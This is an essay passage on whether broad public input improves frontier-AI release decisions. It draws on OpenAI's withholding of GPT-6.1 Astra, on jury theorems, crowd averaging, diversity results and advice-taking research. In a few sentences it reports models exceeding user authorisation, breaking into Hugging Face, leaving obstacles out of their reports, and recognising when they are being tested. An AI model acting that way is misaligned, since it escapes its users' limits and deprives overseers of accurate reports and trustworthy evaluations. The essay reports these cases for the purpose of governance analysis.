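# Does broad public input improve high-stakes AI decisions made by a few people?

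## Who decides, who is heard, and what counts as a better decision

A few people decide which frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) the public gets, under what rules and at what risk. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Under OpenAI's published rules the choice belonged to its chief executive, and nobody outside the company and its board had a vote.

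Public input means views, judgements or information from people not chosen for their expertise or office. Companies and governments have begun to collect it on AI. Its advocates hope that it will lead to better decisions and that people will accept those decisions more readily. It is much harder to check whether decisions improve than whether people accept them, and doing so requires being clear about who decides and what "better" means.

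### The final deciders

A final decider is the person or small group with authority to settle a matter, regardless of the advice they receive. In frontier AI, final deciders are mostly company leaders, boards and trusts, ministers and regulators, and appointed drafters.

Company leaders decide on releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for models that could cause severe harm, sets out the procedure. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, and it can decide without the group if it wants to. (These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting them in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting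 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so details may have changed.)

Boards and trusts oversee company leadership. At OpenAI, the board can reverse decisions, and its safety and security committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership. The committee had four members when OpenAI described it in *Update on safety and security practices*: a professor of machine learning, the head of a technology company, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Anthropic has a trust whose members choose some of the company's directors.

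Ministers, legislators and regulators write and enforce the laws that companies must follow when they make decisions. California and the European Union both have rules for frontier models. Much of the detail in the European rules comes from specialists whom EU officials appointed to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Better is not the same as more accepted

Decision quality is how well a decision fits the facts, covers the relevant risks and serves the interests of those affected. Legitimacy is whether people have reason to accept the decision as rightfully made. The two can be judged independently. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, for example, Jackson (2026) says that OpenAI was right to withhold the model but that a private company should not be the one making that choice.

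Many arguments for public input conflate better policy with greater public trust. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that building public input into institutions produces superior policy outcomes. His example is Taiwan, where former digital minister Audrey Tang reported that citizens' trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after the government introduced new digital tools and a new style of communication. Plenty else happened in Taiwan in those six years. Even if the new methods caused the whole rise, it doesn't show that policy improved, because a government could earn the same trust with mediocre policies and good communication.

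Legitimacy does affect the quality of a decision in one way. People evade rules they regard as imposed on them, and a rule that everybody evades has little effect. That is a reason to count acceptance as one influence on whether a decision works, but not to judge whether the decision was right by how widely people accept it.

### Five tests of quality

The definition of quality is too loose to apply to a case as it stands. These tests are more usable.

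1. Accuracy about the facts. Did the deciders believe true things, with about the right confidence? In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of September 2026, the company concluded that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it at every stage. That is either so or not so. It can also be hard to establish. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version showed more signs of recognising when it was under test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.
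2. Coverage of the relevant risks. A decider can be accurate about every risk on the list and miss the one that isn't there. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into other policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, has harmful manipulation as one of four main risk categories. The Preparedness Framework also tracks a capability only if the resulting harm would be immediate or beyond remedy, so a slow and repairable harm does not qualify, however many people it touches.
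3. Fit with the values of those affected, meaning users, but also workers, bystanders and anyone else who bears the consequences. A decision can rest on perfect forecasts and still fail here.
4. Resistance to the deciders' own interests. Would they have chosen the same with nothing to gain? Jackson points out that having the best model on the market pays, and that some users responded to OpenAI's announcement by promising to switch to Anthropic. California has sued OpenAI and alleges, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that its culture puts growth ahead of safety; no court had ruled on this at the time of that report. OpenAI, for its part, says it paused training in September at a real competitive cost, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) recounts.
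5. Whether anyone can carry the decision out. In the same essay in which it mentioned that cost, OpenAI proposed limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. A limit of that kind needs a measure. The company suggested perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Without some such measure nobody could tell when a model had crossed the line.

The five tests can conflict. For example, a longer list of risks improves coverage but may produce a rule too unwieldy to follow. There is no agreed way to combine the tests into one score, so "better" has to mean better on at least one test and not clearly worse on the others.

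None of them depends on how things turned out, and this is deliberate. Suppose a release carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Nine times in ten, nothing happens and the deciders look wise. They could take the same gamble six times and still be more likely than not to avoid disaster (0.9 to the sixth power is about 0.53). Decisions to hold back are even harder to judge by results, because nobody sees what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public hands. Outcomes are informative across many forecasts, since about a tenth of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, but a single release provides very little evidence. It is fairer to judge a decision by whether it made sense given what the deciders knew at the time or could have found out with reasonable effort.

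### Questions of fact and questions of value

Release decisions involve both a question of fact (how likely a harm is) and a question of value (how much harm is acceptable, and for whom), and the two usually appear in the same sentence. The likelihood of a harm is a question of fact even when the answer is very uncertain.

Take GPT-6.1 Astra again. How often the model exceeds its authority in tests is a matter of fact, and so is whether it would do so as often in real use. But Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task meets friction. The new model was less lazy than its predecessors. How many unauthorised actions is a finished task worth? No test result can answer that. The gains and losses also fall on different people, since the customer gets the finished task while the owner of some outside computer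 system may get an intruder. (Two models under test at OpenAI had broken into another company, Hugging Face, that summer.)

About seven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting had counted against GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI held back. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been sound, since GPT-6.1 may have been far worse, but the published finding alone does not show how much poor reporting OpenAI would accept or why.

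Risk thresholds, the stated levels of risk above which a company may not develop or release a system, also look technical, but someone has to choose them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The monetary thresholds differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The two frameworks' thresholds serve different purposes, and OpenAI explains the higher one as a way to give the gravest risks the attention they deserve, so they don't contradict each other. But no experiment could show which threshold is right, or what level of risk is "acceptable". OpenAI describes weighing the scale and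 probability of harm in light of its safeguards, and its section on accepting risk puts no number on the result.

All this suggests a division of labour like the one Rose proposes, in which the public defines values and priorities and experts handle the technical implementation. This is partly right. A virologist knows far more than a randomly chosen citizen about what a model could add to a weapons programme, but has no special standing to decide how many deaths to risk for faster drug discovery. However, values and implementation are harder to separate than the proposal implies. What people want depends on what they believe, so their preferences may change after an hour with the evidence. Lay people also know things that experts don't, such as how a tool gets used in a hospital ward or a classroom. And experts routinely make value choices during implementation, for instance when they decide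 which harms to test for first.

OpenAI accepts that some of these choices are not purely technical. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company wrote that the decision to proceed with AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". How the public would make those choices and how they would bind the chief executive are separate questions.

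### Forms of input

The main ways of hearing people differ in who takes part, how much the participants learn, and what the deciders receive at the end.

| Form | Who takes part | How much they learn | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A sample, ideally representative | Little beyond the wording of the questions | Percentages |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to answer | Whatever they already know or look up | Written comments, sometimes thousands |
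| Mini-public | Citizens chosen by lot, usually balanced by age, sex and the like | A lot, from briefings, witnesses and each other | Recommendations with reasons |
| Deliberative poll | A representative sample that answers the same questions twice | A fair amount, between the two surveys | Opinions before and after, ideally beside a control group |
| Expert panel | People chosen for their knowledge | They arrive informed, and may get inside access | Findings, forecasts, dissents |

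Mini-publics and deliberative polls both rely on deliberation, a structured discussion in which participants receive information, exchange reasons and may change their minds. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes how such a forum runs. The organisers recruit a representative sample and send out briefing materials. Participants talk in small groups, then question experts and policymakers. Siu helps run a Stanford laboratory that organises these events, so she is not a neutral judge of them, but the procedure is easy to verify.

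Consulting more people usually means hearing from each in less depth. A simple random sample of 1,000 people estimates a percentage to within about 3 points at 95% confidence. With 50 people, a plausible size for a mini-public, the margin is about 14 points. A 28 to 22 vote in such a group is therefore weak evidence of national opinion, and the group's reasons are more useful than its vote count. In open consultations, respondents select themselves, and collecting more comments doesn't correct for that. Open consultations are therefore unsuitable for estimating what the population thinks, but they may be the best way to find the one engineer who has noticed a flaw.

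The table includes expert panels, although they are not public input, because frontier AI companies mostly use them and public input would have to improve on them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists third-party tests and independent expert opinion as outside contributions. The newer Frontier Governance Framework adds that the company "may" also consult unnamed "other stakeholders". OpenAI expanded its use of experts in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, who also thinks the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. This is serious scrutiny of whether the models behave as OpenAI believes,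 but it shows hardly anything about how much risk people outside the company would accept.

### Three conditions for input to help

Hearing more people improves a decision only if they contribute something the deciders lack, such as a fact, a risk the deciders had not listed, knowledge of what people would put up with, or a judgement from someone with no money at stake. Siu argues that diverse groups can raise questions that internal teams miss. This is plausible, and one could check it by asking the internal team to list its questions first, then comparing that list with the group's. If the lists match, the exercise has not improved the quality of the decision, though it may have made the decision more legitimate.

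The valuable part of the input can then be lost in summarising. No chief executive will read 5,000 comments, so somebody, often on the decider's own staff, condenses them to a few pages, and conditions and minority warnings are the first things cut. Siu reports that a recurring theme in forums on AI chatbots was that people were open to various uses as long as they were properly informed. If a summary omits that condition, the finding becomes a blanket endorsement. Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as thezvi quotes them, partly protect against this kind of loss. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Members of the public rarely get such terms.

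Finally, the deciders must take up the input. Uptake is the extent to which input changes what they do. Nearly all of it is non-binding advice, which they may accept, alter or ignore. Even OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release, so a citizens' panel is unlikely to get that power. Advice can also change little if it arrives after the launch date is fixed.

All three conditions have to hold together. To use invented figures, if each held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold only about a third of the time (0.7 cubed is 0.34), so even a well-run forum can fail to improve a decision. Even when all three hold, the decision may not improve, because deciders can faithfully adopt a novel, well-summarised mistake. They can also pick out the comments that favour what they had already planned, which looks like uptake from the outside. Telling the difference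 requires the plan from before the consultation, the decision that followed, and some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway.

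## When many judgements beat a few

A crowd can improve a decision even if none of its members knows more than the deciders do. If each person's judgement is slightly better than a guess and their mistakes are unrelated, most of the mistakes cancel out when the judgements are counted. This is the oldest argument for asking many people, and it has a proof that makes its conditions explicit. The main difficulty is the condition that people's mistakes be unrelated.

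### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. In it, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half and doesn't depend on whether other voters are right. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

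With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, about 0.17, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, about 0.41. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time, only 2.5 percentage points better than a single voter. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, which is much worse than asking one person.

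A small group of good judges can match a large group of mediocre ones. Three independent people who are each right 75% of the time reach a correct majority about 84% of the time, the same as the 101 voters at 55%. Mixing the two kinds of judge can be less accurate than using either a good judge alone or a large group of mediocre ones. If an expert who is right 90% of the time has an equal vote with two 55% voters, their majority is right only about 75% of the time. It would take roughly 160 of the 55% voters, without the expert, to match the expert's accuracy.

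The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups are more reliable. One reply is that nobody can be sure who the competent people are. A university degree, for example, may be a poor guide to judgement on the question at hand, and a group might do worse if it excludes people without one. This reply is fair for elections but weaker for narrow technical questions, where somebody can check people's track records.

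*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original assumptions of the Condorcet Jury Theorem: equal competence, better-than-chance reliability, independence, exactly two options, and a vote from everyone. Mathematicians have since relaxed most of these, but the better-than-chance assumption is hard to do without, and people often take it for granted. According to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021), the theorem's conclusion is very unlikely to hold for independent voters without particular evidence that they are competent. It becomes likely again if votes are weighted by how rational each voter is, even imperfectly. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust a crowd whose competence on the topic nobody has checked.

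### When everyone makes the same mistake

Votes are usually not independent, even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other. Voters read the same reports, learned the same concepts at school and may be sitting in the same hot room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such factors common causes. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

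Suppose a common source misleads everybody in 30% of cases, and each voter is right only 40% of the time in those cases. To keep the average at 55%, each voter must be right about 61.4% of the time in the other cases (0.7 × 0.614 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.55). Each voter is then as accurate overall as before, but the majority is less accurate.

| Number of voters | Independent, each right 55% of the time | Independent, each right 45% of the time | Right 55% on average, with a shared misleading source in 30% of cases |
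|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 62% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 70% |

In the last column, a large crowd is almost always right when the shared source is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads. The source is sound in 70% of cases, so the crowd's accuracy levels off at 70%, however many more people vote.

*Odds Law* (2026) provides a way to measure the loss. If γ is the correlation between any two voters' being right, then *n* voters determine the result about as precisely as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/γ. In the example, γ is only about 0.04, which would be hard to notice in real data. Even so, by this measure a crowd of any size is equivalent to at most about 26 independent people, and the 101 voters are equivalent to about 21.

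Correlation between voters limits how accurate a large group can become only when shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the bad source had lowered each voter's accuracy to 52% instead of 40%, the majority of a large enough group would still nearly always be right, though the group would have to be larger than without the bad source.

This could plausibly happen when people judge the safety of an AI model. Most people outside the company, and many inside it, rely on the same test results. If the model behaves better because it recognises a test, a possibility raised by OpenAI's own findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, everyone who relies on those results will overestimate its safety in the same way. Consulting ten thousand members of the public who have read the company's summary would do little to correct that error, but a handful of people with separate access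 to the model could help a lot.

The problem is worse when disasters are rare. Suppose nine in ten systems are safe and everyone always votes "safe". Each voter is right 90% of the time, and so is the majority, but they are wrong about every dangerous system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty, the problem of incredible truths, in which people easily fail to recognise a truth so specific that it was unlikely to begin with. For high-stakes decisions, one therefore needs to know how often a group is right about the dangerous cases, not just how often it is right overall.

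### Averaging estimates

Many questions call for a number instead of a yes or no, and here the usual method is to take the average. An exact identity governs how well this works:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 40, and they answer 10, 30 and 50. Their average is 30, which misses by 10, so its squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 100 and 100, which average 366.7. The squared distances of the estimates from their own mean are 400, 0 and 400, so the variance, which is the average of these, is 266.7. Subtracting the variance from the average individual squared error gives the squared error of the group's average, 366.7 − 266.7 = 100.

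The identity holds for any set of numbers. Each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's mean, plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When you square these sums and average them, the cross terms vanish because differences from a mean add up to zero. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the mean. Since variance is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The mean doesn't always beat the best member, though. In the example, the people who said 30 and 50 were each exactly as close to the truth as the mean was.

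Scott Page, who studies diversity in groups, popularised the identity as the Diversity Prediction Theorem. The two terms on the right are not independent, so adding diversity does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate. If a wild guess of 140 replaces the estimate of 50, the variance rises from 266.7 to 3,266.7, but the average squared error rises from 366.7 to 3,666.7. The squared error of the average therefore rises from 100 to 400, which puts the average twice as far from the truth. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, stresses that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles here. Accurate individual estimates guarantee an accurate average, but a wide spread of estimates does not.

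Averaging is useful when errors fall on both sides of the truth. If everyone errs in the same direction, the average will be off in that direction too, however many people contribute.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Voting and averaging combine judgements that people make separately. People can also build on one another's work, and then a mix of approaches may matter more than individual skill. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that the best performers in a large pool tend to resemble one another, so members of a team made up of them get stuck at the same points, while members of a randomly chosen team do not.

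Their theorem concerns a search for the best option in a finite set. A "problem solver" is a rule that takes a starting option and returns one at least as good. Solvers work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can improve the result. Romaniega gives a small example with four options, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1.

| Starting option | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
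|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best on average, reaching a value of 3/4 over all four starting points, while the other two reach 11/16. But from option a, Solver 1 goes to b and stays there, and so would any number of copies of it. If Solver 2 takes over at b, the team gets to c, and Solver 1 can then finish by moving to d.

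The theorem needs several assumptions for this to happen in general:

- All solvers rank the options in the same way, no two options are equally good, and there is a single best one.
- No solver ever makes things worse, and applying the same solver twice achieves nothing more.
- Every solver fails from some starting point, and one solver is the best on average.
- At every option short of the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
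- There is an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver.

Under these assumptions a large enough random team beats an equally large team of the "best" solvers, with probability one.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Throwing the die 50 times almost certainly gives at least one copy of each solver. Throwing it 10,000 times and picking the best 50 solvers from the results almost certainly gives 50 copies of the best one. The first group beats the second because it contains the best solver and the other five, who by assumption can always get it unstuck. Thompson points out that this has no bearing on hiring, because nobody can hire 50 copies of an applicant, and 50 real people would divide up the work.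 She also found a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. The theorem fails if two options may be equally good, and the assumption that no two are corrects this.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation using 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved when it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. A team of ten randomly chosen solvers did better than a team of the ten best individual solvers out of all 6,840.

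Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's result but offered randomness as another explanation. Computer scientists have long known that randomness often improves search methods. To support her explanation, she built teams with the maximum possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, which counts the positions in which two solvers' steps differ. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

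*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) judged Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but granted that her discussion of randomisation was valuable. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defended diversity as the real cause of the random teams' success and called for greater clarity about how to measure it. Thompson's measure does seem to be flawed, because it counts the steps 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different even though both solvers try the same three lengths. In the lists she printed, her ten best solvers use only ten of the twenty possible step lengths between them, while one random team uses nineteen. This is only one comparison, but it fits Hong and Page's explanation fairly well.

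It is less clear whether the effect carries over to real problems. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* finds that random teams tend to be more diverse than expert teams when, among other conditions, good options sit right beside bad ones and many search methods are available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence about when. Earlier research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that diversity matters more for estimating quantities, and ability for hard technical or mathematical problems.

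The political theorist Hélène Landemore built a case for democracy on these results. She argues that more participants bring more ways of thinking to a decision, so if diversity of thought matters more than individual ability, an inclusive assembly should decide better than a small group of experts. She calls this step from group size to performance "Numbers Trump Ability". Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Diversity and Democracy* that people have typically taken Hong and Page's model to favour democracy over epistocracy, or government by experts.

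Romaniega objects that politics doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because citizens don't share one ranking of outcomes and sometimes make a proposal worse. He also shows that the same assumptions imply that a large random group always reaches the perfect answer unanimously. If that seems absurd for a parliament, there is reason to reject the assumptions. With assumptions he considers more realistic, he derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, though this result depends on its assumptions as much as the original does.

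Thompson and Romaniega are right that the theorem cannot support Landemore's argument. Her claim could still be true, but it would need evidence from real groups. The model does depend on people recognising a better answer when someone shows it to them, and this condition is worth checking in any consultation. An outsider who finds a way to break into a system can demonstrate it, so it hardly matters how many useless suggestions other people send in. Nobody can give a similar demonstration that a model will cause harm in three years. *The more the merrier?* reports an experiment in which larger groups had no clear advantage on complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate.

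### What discussion adds and what it costs

Discussion should hurt a majority vote by making voters less independent, but it may also help by making them better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as the sharing of sources, so that evidence that influenced one person's vote now influences several, and conjectures that this usually makes individual voters more competent. Sharing sources also makes their votes more correlated, although the votes can still be independent given those sources. If discussion led the 101 independent voters in the earlier example to a single shared opinion, that opinion would have to be right more than 84% of the time to beat the majority vote they would have cast without talking.

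Experiments with "hidden profiles", a design Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, test whether group members share what they know. The experimenters distribute facts so that the full set favours one option while each member's own share favours another. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to launch a product. All three know the same four reasons to launch. There are six equally weighty reasons to wait, and each member knows a different two. Each member sees four reasons to launch and two to wait, so a vote without discussion would be unanimous for launching. That would be the wrong decision, because the committee as a whole knows six reasons to wait and only four to launch.

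Discussion could solve the problem completely, but in these experiments it often doesn't. Groups spend most of their time on facts everybody already knows, and tend to pick the option those facts favour. Part of the reason is probability. If each member of a three-person group mentions any given fact they know 40% of the time, a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact that only one knows comes up 40% of the time. This is discouraging for public input, because the best reason to invite someone is often a fact that only they know.

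Social influence can do harm even without conversation. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate factual quantities several times and let some of them see others' answers between rounds. Their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not shrink correspondingly. The identity for averages shows how this can happen. If people who said 10, 30 and 50 see one another's answers and move to 25, 30 and 35, their average squared error falls from 366.7 to 116.7, but the average of their estimates is still 30 and still misses the true value by 10. An observer would find their growing agreement encouraging, even though the group's estimate is no more accurate.

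Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, suspected that earlier studies had found harm partly because participants saw each other's answers but could not discuss them. They ran an experiment with a live audience of 5,180 people. Each person first wrote down answers to eight questions about quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. People then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

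Averaging the whole audience's first answers cut the error by 52% compared with individual answers, as averaging a crowd's answers usually does. Averaging the answers that small groups agreed on after discussion cut it further. Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four groups' answers, representing 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial answers.

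On questions the groups had not discussed, second answers were at most 3% better than first ones, so the groups' improvement did not come merely from trying again. The groups' answers were also more accurate than those produced by applying any of seven simple formulas to the members' initial answers, including taking the median and following the most confident member. In a follow-up with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had helped them most in reaching agreement. These reports are weaker evidence than the comparison with the formulas, because people like to believe that they reached their answers by reasoning.

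The benefit depended on having several groups. A single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' initial answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten initial answers. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Averaging across groups then cancelled much of the error. Taking each revised answer from a different group, instead of several from the same group, reduced the error by a further 26%, and averaging five such answers gave a better estimate than averaging the entire audience's initial answers.

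A public assembly that meets as one body, or a board that talks until it agrees, is statistically a single group. The same people might be more useful at several separate tables, provided the organisers record each table's conclusion before the tables compare notes. However, the audience was answering questions with known answers in which nobody had a stake. The groups discussed only four of these questions, including one about the Eiffel Tower, for a minute each. The result may not hold for an assembly that spends two days on the risks of a new technology.

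Forecasting tournaments come closer to real decisions, because the questions concern future events and take months to resolve. Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency to forecast world events alone or in teams, and the teams were more accurate. Their members could exchange evidence over a long period and received scores on how their forecasts turned out. Citizens' panels rarely offer either, so the result shows what discussion can achieve in good conditions more than what a typical panel will achieve. (Forecasts about AI risk raise problems of their own, since many of the events in question lie decades ahead.)

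Discussion can also cause group polarisation, in which people who already lean one way lean further that way after talking. A member who is mildly in favour hears mostly arguments in favour, including some new ones, and becomes more strongly in favour. Navajas and colleagues connect the widening gap between their groups to this effect. It did no harm in their study because the errors of different groups partly offset each other. If all the groups had started with the same lean, the average would have moved further that way too. Averaging across twenty tables would not prevent this if they were all filled with people who fear a technology, or all with its developers.

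People do not always polarise, even on political subjects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made people's judgements more accurate and less polarised despite political bias. It also cites work by Baccini and colleagues (2023), who found that the outcome depends on how strong the bias is and that small groups are more likely than large ones to reach the truth.

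Discussion seems to help most when members hold different evidence and can show each other why an answer is better, and least when they have all read the same briefing and have little to share except how confident they are. Having members write down their judgements first helps to preserve information that would otherwise be lost in the discussion. It also lets the organisers see afterwards whether members were persuaded by a better argument or just moved closer to each other's views.

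### Questions without a right answer

Every result so far assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the controversial philosophical premise of jury theorems. This assumption holds for the height of a tower and for how often an AI model exceeds its instructions in real use, even if nobody knows the figure yet. Critics of Landemore doubt that it holds for political and moral choices.

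The premise does not require belief in moral facts that are independent of human beings. If a society has already settled on a standard, there can be a right answer about whether a given decision meets it. A crowd might therefore be good at judging whether a release satisfies a risk threshold that somebody has set, but that does not make the crowd, or anyone else, accurate about where to set the threshold.

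In some jury theorems, each voter judges which option is better for himself or herself, rather than answering a question common to all voters. There is often a correct answer, and people may know it better than a company does. But even if everyone judges correctly, the vote shows only which option benefits the majority. Suppose a new system saves 70 people $10 each and costs 30 others $100 each. If everyone votes in their own interest, the system wins 70 to 30, at a net loss of $2,300. Even if the system produced a net gain, it would still be an open question whether the 30 should bear the loss.

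Misleading averages can be harder to notice, because averaging always produces a number. Suppose we ask three people how many deaths a company may risk for a useful product, and they answer 0, 50 and 1,000. The average is 350. There is no true value to compare it to, so the squared error in the identity is undefined and only the variance is left. That variance measures disagreement between people who may all have their facts right, and whoever takes the average has already decided that their answers should count equally.

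## What decision-makers do with advice they are free to ignore

The final decider can usually ignore the public's advice, however well the crowd pools its judgement. Even deciders who want only to be accurate tend to trust their own first estimate too much. Deciders whose goals differ from the public's have another reason to ignore its advice, because they can't tell whether people are reporting what they know or pushing for what they want.

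### Trusting one's own first estimate

Psychologists study advice-taking with a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, such as the number of calories in an orange, then sees somebody else's estimate and gives a final answer. A simple formula measures how much the judge listened:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

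Suppose a chief executive puts the risk of serious harm from a product at 10%, and a public panel puts it at 40%. If she gives the panel's figure a weight of 30%, her new estimate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. The panel has almost doubled her estimate, but if company policy is to hold back any product with a risk of 20% or more, she still releases the product.

If she had simply averaged the two figures, she would have got 25% and held the product back. Averaging is usually the most successful strategy in these experiments, according to *Seeking advice*, and the field's most consistent finding is that people underweight others' estimates. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting.

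Asking more people barely increases the influence of their advice. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give a set of outside opinions about the same total weight whether it contains two, four or eight. If eight people separately told the chief executive 40%, she would still end at 19%. If she gave all nine estimates, including her own, equal weight, she would end at about 37%, which is the right answer only if the nine are equally well informed and make unrelated mistakes. Yaniv's finding is discouraging for public consultation, whose main advantage is often the number of people consulted.

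An average weight of 30% may also hide large differences. *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their own estimate with the advice in only some cases. If 60% of decision-makers give the advice and their own estimate equal weight, and 40% ignore the advice, the average weight is 30%, though nobody gives it that weight. How much a panel's report influences a decision may then depend on which kind of decision-maker receives it.

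Power seems to make people listen less. Kelly See and colleagues (2011) surveyed professionals and ran experiments in which they made some participants feel more powerful than others. The more powerful took less advice, apparently because they were more confident. Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2012) reported a similar pattern. Laboratory experiments make people feel powerful only briefly, so the size of the effect on executives who have held power for years is unknown.

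One explanation for the discounting, which Yaniv describes, is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for anyone else's. If this is right, a panel should send its reasons along with its percentages. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* offers a more forgiving explanation. Participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory, trusting people too readily can end very badly, and participants may bring their caution with them. How much caution is sensible depends on what the advisers want.

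### When talk is cheap

Economists call a message cheap talk if people can send it without effort or penalty, nobody can verify it, and the listener is free to ignore it. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing. A passenger, for example, has no reason to give a taxi driver the wrong address. But suppose many people want stricter rules on a product than the company that makes it. If the company believed every report of danger, those people would benefit from reporting danger even if they had seen none. The company knows this, so it discounts all the reports, including the true ones.

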